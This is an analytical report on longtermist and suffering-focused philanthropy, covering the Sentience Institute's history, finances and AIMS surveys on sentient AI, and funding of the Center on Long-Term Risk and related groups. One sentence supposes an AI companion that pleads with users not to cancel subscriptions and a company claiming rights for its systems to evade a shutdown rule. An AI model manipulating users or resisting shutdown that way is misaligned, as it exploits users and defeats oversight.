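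In its early research on animals and the history of social change, the Institute surveyed Americans about farming, collected the evidence for and against different kinds of advocacy, and wrote case studies of the British antislavery movement, nuclear power and genetically modified food. The study of modified food found that the firms that developed the crops had started with moral aims, but the public came to see them as interested only in profit. The Institute therefore thought that companies that grow meat from animal cells should emphasize their moral motives.

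### How the description changed

The founders wanted a society that fully considers the interests of all sentient beings, whatever their species or "substrate" (the material a mind runs on). This goal included digital minds from the beginning. But the founders didn't expect to raise much money for research on artificial sentience (AI systems that can have good or bad experiences), and farmed-animal groups already wanted more research.

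In 2017 the founders presented the Sentience Institute as a think tank for expanding the moral circle, with a first focus on farmed animals and "an emphasis on far future impact". A donor who cared only about chickens could support this, and so could a suffering-focused or mainstream longtermist. But the founders also saw that moral circle expansion had been left "kind of homeless" because it lay between animal advocacy and work on the far future.

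Apart from the Foundation, the documented donors of this period focused on animal welfare. EA Funds' *November 2017* (2017) records a "small experimental grant" of $10,000 to the Institute from its Animal Welfare Fund, whose manager also worked at Open Philanthropy. He thought the farmed-animal movement needed better research, and the Institute's first survey had impressed him. EA Funds' *March 2018* (2018) records another $70,000 from the fund, enough to pay one researcher for a year. The manager was still unsure whether the Institute would succeed in expanding the moral circle, but he thought it was already useful to animal advocates. The two grants equaled about 43% of the Institute's 2018 revenue.

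In May 2020 the board discussed whether to add artificial sentience as a priority or switch to it completely. Anthis thought the subject was neglected and important in the long term, but wasn't sure the Institute had the right donors and contacts. Another board member, Jorge Lugo, warned that the Institute could lose the momentum it had built among animal advocates. Max Daniel, then the chair, thought a small organization could fill the gap. The Institute chose to work on both animals and artificial sentience, and its work on AI grew.

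By November 2022 the Sentience Institute was describing its work as "longtermist research on social and technological change, particularly moral circle expansion". The description mentioned neither animals nor suffering, so mainstream longtermists could see their own interests in it. In the first half of that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) had listed $50,000 from Tallinn, a mainstream longtermist, for the Institute's general support. This equaled about 27% of the gifts the Institute received that year. The fund's process favors projects that at least one adviser is excited about, so the grant doesn't show that its advisers as a group rated the Institute highly. Because the money was for general support, it also doesn't show which part of the work Tallinn valued.

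The Institute made a separate appeal to donors who focus on animals. It was seeking $90,000 for research on digital minds, but it also welcomed gifts restricted to research on factory farming, and promised to do its best to ensure that these gifts increased only that research. Without such a promise, a charity can spend a restricted gift on animal research and move the same amount of its other money to AI.

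The Institute's current description of its work puts AI first. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives the Institute's subject as "the rise of digital minds". Since a digital mind needn't have any subjective experience, this wording can appeal to people who think machine sentience is nonsense but want to know what happens when millions of users befriend a chatbot. It is unclear who funds the Institute now, because Pauketat thanks "generous donors" without naming them and the public copies of the Institute's tax filings also withhold their names.

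The Institute has always been small. Siviq's *Sentience Institute Inc* gives these figures from the tax filings:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $184,785 | $188,418 | $35,930 |
| 2019 | $311,462 | $192,618 | $154,634 |
| 2020 | $137,812 | $94,613 | $197,833 |
| 2021 | $215,039 | $121,561 | $339,739 |
| 2022 | $210,779 | $171,641 | $310,867 |
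| 2023 | $188,945 | $264,043 | $349,145 |
| 2024 | $53,363 | $164,090 | $378,582 |

The Institute's revenue didn't grow after it adopted longtermist language. But the collapse of FTX in November 2022 made money scarce for effective altruist charities in general, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the new wording worked.

### Why both groups might want a wider moral circle

Suppose a future society contains 100 billion people, whose lives are each worth +1, and a trillion digital minds that can feel. Each digital mind's life is worth +1 if people care about digital minds and −1 if nobody does. These invented numbers show why the subject could matter so much to both suffering-focused and mainstream longtermists.

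A mainstream longtermist counts both the good and the bad. By that count, the society that ignores its digital minds is worth −900 billion, which is worse than extinction, and the society that cares for them is worth 1.1 trillion. Extending concern to digital minds therefore adds 2 trillion and determines whether preventing extinction was good. For someone who counts only suffering, the same change is worth about 1 trillion, because the digital minds no longer suffer.

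The Institute made its case to mainstream longtermists in the essay "The Future Might Not Be So Great", which argued that longtermists often assume without much analysis that the future will be very good. It proposed a "cautious longtermism" that would make sure the future is worth living in before humanity settles the universe. Anthis had earlier argued for putting moral circle expansion ahead of AI alignment, because an aligned AI system won't protect digital minds or animals if the people it serves don't care about them.

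As with AI welfare, the two groups could still disagree about whether to create the digital minds at all. Never creating them would prevent just as much suffering, but mainstream longtermists would count the missing trillion good lives as a loss.

### Objections

People might widen their moral circle and later narrow it again. If each generation has a 10% chance of losing the gain, and nobody ever wins it back, it has about a 12% chance of lasting 20 generations. Supporters can answer that the gain may only have to last until powerful AI systems or a world government fix some set of values in place, which could happen soon. The Institute took this possibility seriously when it planned to compare social change with new technology as ways of ending animal farming. Social change might set a better precedent for later moral progress, while new technology might bring progress faster, before values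 are locked in. But this answer makes the case for moral circle expansion depend on a prediction about lock-in that many people would reject.

Kinder attitudes might also not change behavior. In the Institute's 2021 survey on food, 49% of Americans supported a ban on slaughterhouses. In a national sample three years later, 90% described themselves as meat-eaters. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, worry that people could likewise accept that some AI systems are sentient and have interests but never give them legal or social protection. If so, a survey could record growing concern for digital minds while their treatment got worse.

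*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) discusses how people might ignore AI systems that have experiences, or care about systems that have none. The second error would divert money and sympathy from people and animals. It would also be easy to exploit. A company could design an AI companion that begs users not to cancel their subscriptions, or claim rights for its systems to avoid a safety rule that requires shutting them down.

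In a study of 300 Americans, the Institute found that science-fiction fans and people inclined to see a spirit in technology gave AIs more moral consideration. It said these people might become both the strongest supporters of AI rights and the easiest to fool.

Wider concern could also help extortionists, because a threat to torture digital minds only works against someone who cares about them. People who think the worst suffering will come from conflict therefore have reason to want safeguards against threats alongside any campaign for AI welfare.

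### The AIMS survey

The Institute's best-known project is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which produced the first nationally representative data on what Americans think about sentient AI. Commercial survey panels, including Ipsos, recruit adults to match the US population by age, sex, region, race and ethnicity, education and income, and the researchers adjust the results for any remaining differences from the census. They also register their plans before collecting data, so readers can tell if they leave out questions that produced uninteresting results.

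| Wave | When | Adults surveyed | Support for a ban on developing sentient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 58% |
| Second | Spring 2023 | 1,169 | 62% |
| Third | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 66% |

In a supplemental survey in June and July 2023, the Sentience Institute asked another 1,099 people 111 different questions, mostly about AI safety. The margin of error in the surveys up to then was about three percentage points, according to the institute's press release. Each four-point rise in support for a ban is therefore about as large as chance alone might produce, but an eight-point rise over three years is very unlikely to be due to chance.

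The main survey asks people how much various AIs can think or feel, how they would treat a sentient AI, and how much moral concern they have for about 11 kinds of system, from cleaning robots to digital copies of human brains. It also asks whether they feel threatened by AI and when they expect sentient AI to arrive.

In 2021, 75% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48% that they deserve a place in the moral circle. The researchers had recorded their predictions in advance. Of 24 questions about moral concern, they guessed too low on 18 and too high on six. *Data publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* reports similar mistakes by users of Metaculus, a forecasting website. They underestimated support for legal rights for sentient AI, support for a ban and the public's fear of AI, and overestimated how many people believed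 sentient AI was possible.

ChatGPT was released between the first and second waves, but only nine of the 93 comparisons that Pauketat and her colleagues made between 2021 and 2023 showed a statistically significant change. People felt more threatened by AI, thought existing systems had more mental capacity, especially for analytical thought, and cared more about robot pets. They also thought sentient AI was more likely to exist within 100 years.

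Concern fell on some measures, however. Fewer people than in 2021 thought sentient AIs deserved respect or supported welfare standards for them. These declines were small enough to be chance, but the 2021 data had already shown that people who were more cautious about AI tended to care less about sentient AIs. Pauketat and her colleagues suggest that publicity about the dangers of AI may make people less willing to protect it. That would be awkward for both kinds of longtermists, who want the public to take AI risks seriously and also to treat digital minds well.

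*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the latest published results. In late 2024, 17% of Americans thought sentient AI already existed, 45% thought it didn't and 38% weren't sure. When asked whether sentient AI was possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% weren't sure.

Support for a ban is hard to interpret because some people may want one out of concern that sentient machines could suffer, and others out of fear that they could take over. The result suits a suffering-focused donor better than a mainstream one who hopes for a future full of happy digital minds. Either donor might still welcome a temporary ban while researchers work out how to tell whether a system can suffer.

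The Sentience Institute has told different readers about different parts of the survey. *Public opinion on AI safety*, written for people interested in that subject, stressed that Americans strongly supported regulating and slowing AI, and that only 23% trusted AI companies. It also announced that the public now expected sentient AI in just five years. The median had been ten years in 2021, but the change wasn't statistically significant according to the full report on the 2023 wave, so the short version gave a firmer impression than the data justified.

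### What the survey can't tell us

Public opinion is poor evidence about whether any AI system is sentient. In late 2024, 48% of the national sample reported none of the listed experiences with AI, which included having a conversation with one. The Institute has also published a conference paper arguing that the usual idea of consciousness is too vague for a question like "Is this entity conscious?" to have a precise answer. Respondents who weren't sure may have had the most sensible view. The survey can measure how people might react if they came to believe that a system was sentient, and their reactions could affect laws and products whether or not the belief was true.

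The Institute's percentages for agreement leave out everyone who chose "no opinion". If a fifth of the sample had no opinion about a ban, for example, 66% support would mean only 53% of all adults. The median forecast leaves out everyone who thinks AI will never be sentient, and counts those who think it already is as zero years. Suppose five people answer "already", "5 years", "20 years", "never" and "never". The Institute's method gives a median of 5 years, but including the two "never" answers would make it 20.

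Results also depend on how respondents are recruited. In 2024 the researchers gave the same survey to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website many academics use to find participants, using its "representative sample" option. Their answers differed significantly from the main sample's on 82% of the questions. Prolific respondents expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it, and 57% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% of the main sample.

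Prolific users were more liberal, less religious and much more familiar with AI, but these differences explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. Researchers therefore can't correct for the gap just by adjusting for the characteristics they measured. This is a warning to the whole field, including the Institute, whose own study of 300 Americans had used Prolific. The main survey may have a similar problem, because people who join commercial panels may differ from other Americans in ways nobody has measured.

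### An experiment on animal welfare reforms

Advocates disagree about whether small reforms help or hinder larger ones. People who hear that a company has stopped caging its hens might conclude that animals matter, or that the problem is solved. The same disagreement could arise over the first welfare standards for AI.

The Institute ran a preregistered experiment with 1,520 people and later published it in the journal *Anthrozoös*. One group received information about current farming practices, another about welfare reforms such as cage-free eggs, and a third about an unrelated topic. The researchers compared how strongly the three groups opposed animal farming.

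| Comparison | Difference in opposition to farming (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Current practices, compared with the unrelated topic | 0.17 | Yes |
| Reforms, compared with the unrelated topic | 0.10 | No |
| Reforms, compared with current practices | −0.07 | No |

The measure *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. A *d* of 0.17 is small, and means the average person who learned about current farming was more opposed to it than about 57% of those who read about something else.

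The experiment gives no clear sign that reforms make people complacent, but it can't rule this out. If the three groups were about equal in size, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.12, so hearing about reforms instead of current practices could have lowered opposition by as much as 0.19 or raised it by as much as 0.05. The researchers measured what people said about farming, so the results don't show whether anyone changed what they bought or how they voted.

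### Who has used the findings?

Scholars have shown the most interest. The Institute's papers have passed peer review in psychology, public policy and human-computer interaction, and in 2022 it reported that academics had written to say its research supported their own. Rethink Priorities, another research nonprofit, set out to replicate its survey on animal farming, which takes more work than citing it. The press release also mentions coverage in *Forbes*, *The Guardian* and *Vox*.

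Other nonprofits have also used the research, though its effect on them is hard to determine. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, told the Sentience Institute that it had read the reports for its strategy discussions. At a board meeting in April 2019, Max Daniel asked whether the Good Food Institute had changed its strategy because of the study on genetically modified food. Witwicki knew that it had considered the study, but not whether it had changed anything as a result. In 2018, she had reported that advocates were changing their minds in response to the research, but not yet changing their practices.

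In July 2022 the Institute also held the first of a planned series of calls for organizations working on digital minds. It expected the participants to include two suffering-focused groups, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, and a mainstream longtermist one, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

The Institute wrote *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* to help policymakers understand public opinion, but in its 2022 and 2025 summaries it didn't name any lawmaker or company that had acted on the results. The best-documented case of its research influencing a decision is the Animal Welfare Fund's grant to the Institute.

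That record is thin for nine years' work, but the Institute spent well under $300,000 each year from 2018 to 2024, and changes in moral attitudes would probably be slow and hard to trace to one think tank. The survey may also become more useful over time. If a government someday considers protecting AI systems, or banning sentient ones, it could see what the public thought before the question became urgent.

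### The Institute in 2026

The Institute continues its work with little new money. In 2024 it received $46,641 in gifts, about a quarter of the previous year's total. It spent $110,727 more than it took in, but its investments rose in value by $140,164, so its assets still grew. Those assets would have paid for a little over two more years at the 2024 rate of spending.

In her January 2026 summary, Pauketat asked donors to help keep the "(virtual) lights on". The Institute had run another wave of AIMS in 2025, with a supplement, and continued its survey on animals and food. Its other projects included studies of prejudice against minds based on their substrate and of how people in Japan interact with robots. It had also surveyed and interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika. Larger funders, including Macroscopic Ventures and the Digital Sentience Consortium, have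 meanwhile become interested in the welfare of AI systems.

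## How much of the money was joint, and what did it add?

Suffering-focused and mainstream longtermist funders have often supported the same organizations but have rarely funded anything jointly. The main exception is the Digital Sentience Consortium, which in 2025 invited proposals for work on whether AI systems can have experiences. Outsiders can seldom tell how much a gift added, because that depends on what the other funders would have done without it.

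### Who paid for what

The table lists the documented support for the three organizations that depend on donations. The fourth column shows whether each entry is a payment, a promise or a recommendation.

| Recipient | Donor | Amount and year | Status | Donor's outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Open Philanthropy | $1 million, 2019 | Two-year grant to its parent | Mainstream, with stated doubts about suffering-focused work |
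| | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $200,000, 2025 | Recommended | Mainstream |
| | Cooperative AI Foundation | £74,344, by July 2025 | Grant | "The benefit of all" |
| | Macroscopic Ventures | Unknown | Past grants | Suffering-focused |
| | Foresight Institute, Community Foundation Ireland | Unknown | Grants | Not stated |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Macroscopic Ventures, under its earlier names | $15 million, 2021 | Commitment | Suffering-focused |
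| | Same | $11.4 million over four years, including 2023 and 2024 | Commitment | Same |
| | Same | £1,948,409, 2023 | Paid | Same |
| | Same | $3 million, 2024 | Paid | Same |
| Sentience Institute | Effective Altruism Foundation | $60,000, 2017 | Paid | Suffering-focused |
| | EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund | $10,000 in 2017 and $70,000 in 2018 | Grants | Animal welfare |
| | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $50,000, 2022 | Recommended | Mainstream |
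| | Unnamed donors | $46,641, 2024 | Paid | Unknown |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's four entries overlap, so adding them all gives more than $30 million, about twice what the funder is known to have promised.

The Center on Long-Term Risk names its institutional donors but doesn't say how much each gave. The most important missing figure is Macroscopic Ventures' contribution, because without it outsiders can't work out what share of the Center's money comes from people who share its ethics. Community Foundation Ireland's contribution is also hard to interpret, because community foundations often pass on gifts from private donors.

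Some of these donors are also less independent of each other than they look. Nearly all the Cooperative AI Foundation's money in 2023 and 2024 came from Macroscopic, which already funded the Center. The Foundation's grant to the Center was therefore in effect a small gift from Macroscopic, though it went through a different review.

### How a mainstream fund arrived at $200,000

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the Center on Long-Term Risk came to be on its list. Twelve evaluators worked in three groups: a main group of six, a group of three with a special interest in fairness, and a group of three with a special interest in freedom. Each evaluator estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts.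 The fund's software also created a thirteenth, simulated evaluator by averaging the estimates of the twelve.

The main group recommended nothing for the Center, and neither did the fairness group. The freedom group recommended $83,000 and the simulated evaluator $117,000.

An applicant can get the highest average score even if hardly anyone ranks it first. Suppose each of three evaluators can fund one project. Each gives their own favorite 10 points, the other two evaluators' favorites 1 point each, and a fourth project 7 points. No evaluator would fund the fourth project, but it averages 7 points and each of the others averages 4. The Center may have been in a similar position, though the published group totals don't show how individuals voted.

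The Center's $200,000 was about 0.6% of the $34.33 million recommended in that round. The published list, which covers most of the round, includes neither the Cooperative AI Foundation nor the Sentience Institute. The fund warns that some recommendations may never become grants, for instance if a payment is too hard to arrange.

### What counts as joint support?

Funders who support the same work can coordinate a little or a lot. They can each give separately to the same recipient, contribute to a single call for proposals or a pooled fund, or agree on who gives what and on which conditions.

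| Case | How the funders were connected | Were both groups of longtermists involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk's grants from Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Tallinn | Separate payments | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting research, with grants from Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation | Separate payments | Yes, though the suffering-focused money was indirect |
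| Sentience Institute's grants from the Effective Altruism Foundation and Tallinn | Separate payments, five years apart | Yes |
| Digital Sentience Consortium, 2025 | One call | Yes |
| Call on middle powers by Macroscopic Ventures and Astralis, 2026 | One call | Probably |
| Cooperative AI Foundation's call of up to $10 million, 2026 | One call | No mainstream longtermist funder is named |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | One process, separate amounts | No, both named donors are mainstream |
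| Guidelines of 2019 | Agreed terms, between a funder and its grantee | Yes |

Separate payments are good evidence of a shared priority, because each funder has judged the work worth paying for by its own standards. For example, Open Philanthropy could value the inoculation prompting research as ordinary AI safety research, while a suffering-focused donor could value it as protection against malicious AI systems, and neither had to discuss ethics with the other.

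Funders can share a grant process without pooling their money. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed separate amounts from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. For one research network, it listed $37,000 from one and $166,000 from the other.

There is no public case of a suffering-focused funder and a mainstream one dividing a set of projects between them. The closest example is the 2019 guidelines, but they were about what people wrote, and one party was paying the other. Funders may well make such arrangements privately, since a program officer can easily ask a colleague at another funder whether she plans to support an applicant, and neither has any reason to publish the answer.

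### The Digital Sentience Consortium

Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs its own funds, mainly to reduce catastrophic and existential risks. It directed over $50 million in 2025. In May 2025, it announced the Consortium with Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund, another grantmaker. Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* describes their funding call as the first large-scale call specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. "Digital sentience" here means that a system actually has experiences.

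The call had three tracks, which Longview kept with some changes in 2026:

| Track | Terms in 2025 | Terms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research fellowships, for people with a doctorate or similar experience | One or two years, at $55,000–$100,000 a year through a university or $80,000–$125,000 paid directly | One or two years, at $55,000–$120,000 through a university or $80,000–$150,000 paid directly |
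| Career fellowships, for people moving into the field | Stipend depending on length, location and experience | Same |
| Applied work, including new organizations | No range stated | Typically $50,000–$2 million |

Longview didn't state the total available in either year, and its pages on the 2025 call don't list the winners. The best lead on a winner is Neuromatch's *AI Sentience Scholars Program*, a six-month, part-time research program for early-career scientists that began as a pilot in 2026. Neuromatch names Longview as the program's funder but doesn't mention the Consortium, so the money may have come from another part of Longview's budget.

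The selection criteria help explain why funders with different ethics could take part. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, the ideal applicant would understand how digital sentience interacts with existential risk from AI, and the partners preferred a sensible approach over advocacy for any one viewpoint. In *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2025), who manages the work at Longview, particularly favored projects that people with very different moral views could support, such as research to understand the problem better. These criteria avoid the divisive question of whether to create happy digital minds.

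Freitas-Groff estimated that only a few dozen people worked on these questions full time. In such a small field, three separate calls would have made the same applicants write three proposals, and the same experts would probably have had to review them.

A pool can also change which projects get money. As an invented example, suppose a funder has a 70% chance of supporting a good project and a 30% chance of supporting a bad one. If three such funders decide independently, at least one will support a good project 97% of the time and a bad project 66% of the time. If they rely on a single panel that is only as accurate as each of them, the chances fall to 70% and 30%, so fewer bad projects get funded, but fewer good ones do too.

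That caution may suit a subject in which one careless campaign could embarrass everyone involved. But Freitas-Groff also wanted to try a variety of promising approaches and see which worked, and a single panel is likely to reject some of the more unusual ones. The partners could get the benefits of both caution and variety by sharing an application form but choosing grants separately. They haven't said publicly whether they did this.

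### Who took part in the 2026 round?

Longview Philanthropy (2026) announced the next round as its own, and its *Request for Proposals* (2026) doesn't name another funder. The only named partner is Future Impact Group, which helped review applications for the career fellowships and organize networking. *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI* (Will, Mitch and colleagues) also describes the round as Longview's, with Future Impact Group as a partner on those fellowships.

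The Navigation Fund had meanwhile handed its part of the work to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. Astera is supporting a neuroscience program on how the brain produces conscious experience and plans to spend over $600 million on it in the next decade.

Macroscopic Ventures still lists AI welfare as one of its main areas. It may have contributed to the 2026 round without being named, since Longview told applicants that extra resources would be at its donors' discretion and didn't say who the donors were. But as far as public records show, the three-way pool lasted one round.

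Longview's interests moved closer to cooperative AI in 2026. Besides research on what would make an AI system's experiences good or bad, it wanted more work on trade between AI agents and how that trade would affect the agents' own interests, if they have any. Longview noted that people had already discussed these interactions from a safety perspective.

### What does a gift add?

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a grant or organization. It can be much smaller than the gift suggests because of funging, where one donor's gift leads another to give less to the same recipient and more elsewhere.

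Imagine a group that needs $1 million to study conflict between AI systems. A mainstream funder would give it $600,000 if nobody else gave anything. A suffering-focused funder also has $1 million to spend and can use it in three ways:

| The suffering-focused funder's choice | The group gets | The mainstream funder's next choice gets | The suffering-focused funder's next choice gets |
|---|---|---|---|
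| Gives the group nothing | $600,000 | $0 | $1 million |
| Pays for everything | $1 million | $600,000 | $0 |
| Pays the missing $400,000 | $1 million | $0 | $600,000 |

If the suffering-focused funder pays for everything, the group gains only $400,000. The other $600,000 in effect goes to whatever the mainstream funder supports next. That is fine if the next choice is research on AI welfare. But if it is preventing extinction, the suffering-focused funder may think the money does no good, or even does slight harm.

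Paying only the missing $400,000 is clearly better for the suffering-focused funder, because the group still gets its $1 million and the remaining $600,000 goes to something the funder chose. But the mainstream funder would also rather pay only what is missing. If each waits for the other to give first, the group may run out of money even though both wanted it to survive. Funders with a shared priority are therefore in something like the game of Chicken that Clifton described. Agreeing on shares of a pooled fund is one way to avoid this.

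Matching pledges are another form of joint funding. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, Tallinn could promise to add, say, 50 cents, $1 or $3 for every dollar an applicant raised from outsiders, up to a limit. The fund gave applicants who accepted such pledges a boost in its calculations. More than a quarter of the money it recommended took the form of matching pledges, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's $200,000 did not.

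If the pledge is sincere, an outside gift brings in more of Tallinn's money instead of replacing it. A $100,000 gift matched one to one gives the recipient $200,000. But Tallinn would otherwise have spent the second $100,000 on something else, possibly something the outside donor would value just as much.

### Estimates for real grants

We can't observe what funders would have done without Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to the Effective Altruism Foundation, but we can infer something from the accounts. The grant covered about half of the foundation's budget for 2020, so losing it would have been hard at first. But by the end of 2020, the closely connected Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures, had about $45 million, enough to pay the whole budget many times over. The grant therefore probably added most to the research in its first year, and later may mainly have saved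 money for another funder with similar aims.

The $50,000 that Tallinn gave the Sentience Institute in 2022 is easier to assess. The Institute started that year with $339,739 and took in about $39,000 more than it spent. If the gift arrived that year, the Institute would otherwise have run a deficit of about $11,000, which its savings could easily have covered. So the gift mostly added to the Institute's savings at first, though it may have paid for more research in 2023, when the Institute spent much more than it received.

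The best evidence about the Digital Sentience Consortium comes from a later appeal to donors. About $2.5 million worth of proposals had passed review but still had no funding, according to Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*, a copy of Longview's page for donors. This suggests the Consortium had more good applicants than it could fund, in which case another dollar would have paid for more work. By contrast, the Cooperative AI Foundation committed much less to new research in 2024 than it had planned, so an extra dollar would probably have gone into its reserves.

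But Longview had a reason to make the unfunded proposals sound attractive. Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund presumably had the chance to fund them but didn't, although Macroscopic allocated $30 million to grants and investments that year. They may have used up their budgets for the subject, or thought less of the proposals than Longview did.

Longview also asked research fellowship applicants what they would do without a fellowship in 2025, including their best guess at another source of money and how likely they were to get it. The answers would be very useful for estimating how much the fellowships displaced other funding, but applicants have an incentive to play down their alternatives. That incentive was even stronger for the 2026 career fellowships, because Longview said it would prioritize people who couldn't easily do the work otherwise.

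Funging, where one funder's grant replaces money another would have given, could soon matter more in work on digital minds. *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, now appears open to funding work on digital minds that Coefficient Giving recommends. While a funder as large as Good Ventures stayed out, Macroscopic's grants displaced little mainstream money. If Good Ventures starts giving regularly, some of Macroscopic's grants may only free Good Ventures' money for other causes.

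Early money can also attract later donors. Macroscopic paid for the Cooperative AI Foundation's staff and grants for years before Google DeepMind and others joined the foundation's 2026 call. The founding gift has added more than its own value if they joined because an established charity was ready to run the call, but less if they would have paid another organization to run the same one.

### The shortfall of 2022–23

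At the end of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk was suddenly short of money. Writing a few weeks after the FTX exchange collapsed, it attributed the shortfall to "recent events" (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022). It cut its planned budget by 30% and also accepted voluntary pay cuts from its staff, but still had only enough money for six months.

The Center set three fundraising goals. With $750,000 it could keep going for nine months, long enough to look for a grant from a large institutional funder. With $2.17 million it would have enough for a year and could reverse some of the cuts, and with $3.18 million, enough for 15 months, it could also hire a few people. The smallest goal implies that three months cost about $750,000, so Open Philanthropy's entire 2019 grant would have lasted only four months.

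The Center didn't say which donor it had lost or which had become less certain. Macroscopic, then called Polaris Ventures, is an obvious candidate, since it had about $30 million stuck at FTX and its president chaired the Center's board. A commenter on the appeal hoped the Center would someday have "a big donor again".

Another reader asked whether a $1,000 gift would be wasted if the Center missed its targets. The Center replied that this could happen only if it became insolvent in the short term, which it thought very unlikely. Otherwise the money would still help it avoid or delay cuts.

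Other charities have worried about relying on one source for a much smaller share of their money. The Long-Term Future Fund, a mainstream grantmaker, got about 45% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and decided it should become more independent. Open Philanthropy helped by offering to match gifts from small donors two to one, up to $3.5 million.

Adding a mainstream donor doesn't always make a charity much safer. Suppose each of two donors has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If their fortunes are unrelated, both fail in only 1% of years, but if they hold the same investment, the figure could be close to 10%. FTX's collapse hurt effective altruist charities generally, so the Center had to look for new donors when many other charities were looking too. The main funders on both sides later had ties to Anthropic.

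The Center on Long-Term Risk was in a much more comfortable financial position when it appealed in 2025 for 2026 funding. Donations would mostly pay for growth, whereas in 2022 they had helped to keep existing staff. The Center wanted $400,000 to pay for computing and to hire up to three researchers for its experiments, another for its work on strategy, and a community coordinator. It also wanted to maintain 12 months of reserves, twice what it had at the end of 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 in 2025, half of the $400,000 target, but the Center didn't say whether it had already counted that money.

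### The same people on both sides

Macroscopic has unusually close ties to the organizations it has funded. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* names Ruairí Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz as Macroscopic's founders. Three of them appear below, along with Jesse Clifton.

| Person | Role at Macroscopic Ventures | Roles at organizations it has funded |
|---|---|---|
| Ruairí Donnelly | Co-founder and president | Chair of the Center on Long-Term Risk's board in 2022, trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation until June 2025 |
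| Jonas Vollmer | Co-founder | Helped run the Center's parent until 2020, on the Center's board in 2022 |
| David Althaus | Co-founder | Worked for the Center's parent |
| Jesse Clifton | Grantmaking officer | Executive director of the Center until January 2025 and now a trustee, trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation since June 2025 |

In 2022, two of the Center's five board members had helped found one of its funders. Clifton now works for that funder, Macroscopic, and helps oversee two of its past grantees. Macroscopic hired him to lead its animal welfare grants, so neither grantee obviously depends on his decisions. But the Foundation's four-year commitment ends in 2026, and any discussion with Macroscopic about renewing it will be with the employer of one of the Foundation's trustees.

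There are good reasons for such overlap. Few people can judge whether a new result on safe Pareto improvements is important, and Clifton has worked on the subject for years. A funder who knows the researchers can also act faster and ask better questions than one who has only read an application. Insiders are not always lenient, either. Clifton stopped running the Center because he doubted that anyone could tell whether its work reduced suffering, which is a more serious criticism than most outsiders have made.

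People who have worked together for a decade tend to share assumptions. If they are wrong to think that conflict between AI systems is a major source of future suffering, the researcher, the board and the funder could all accept a grant proposal based on that idea. Friendship also makes it harder to turn down a renewal, especially when the applicant would then have to lay off people the funder knows.

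Even small amounts of mainstream money are useful, because a $200,000 recommendation from evaluators outside this circle is better evidence of quality than a larger gift from Macroscopic. The public can also inspect some of the reasoning, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund named nine of its 12 evaluators and published each group's total. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had both praised and criticized the Center in 2022, was one of the six evaluators in the main group. That group recommended nothing, although its total doesn't show his own view.

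Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, praised the Center more warmly in a testimonial for the 2022 appeal. He wrote that its subjects seemed to him the most important ones for reducing future suffering, and that its staff had shown competence at producing new knowledge about them. But the Center chose which testimonials to print, and an analyst's praise doesn't show that Open Philanthropy funded its work.

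Mainstream evaluators mostly ask whether the Center on Long-Term Risk is good for the long-term future by their own standards. A donor who wants to know whether funding it is the best way to reduce suffering needs an evaluator who shares that goal but has no stake in the answer, and such people are hard to find. Even Tobias Baumann, who co-founded the separate Center for Reducing Suffering, was on the Center on Long-Term Risk's board in 2022. Macroscopic could commission a skeptic from outside the field to review a sample of its old grants and publish the results, which would be cheap for a funder with up to $100 million a year to allocate.
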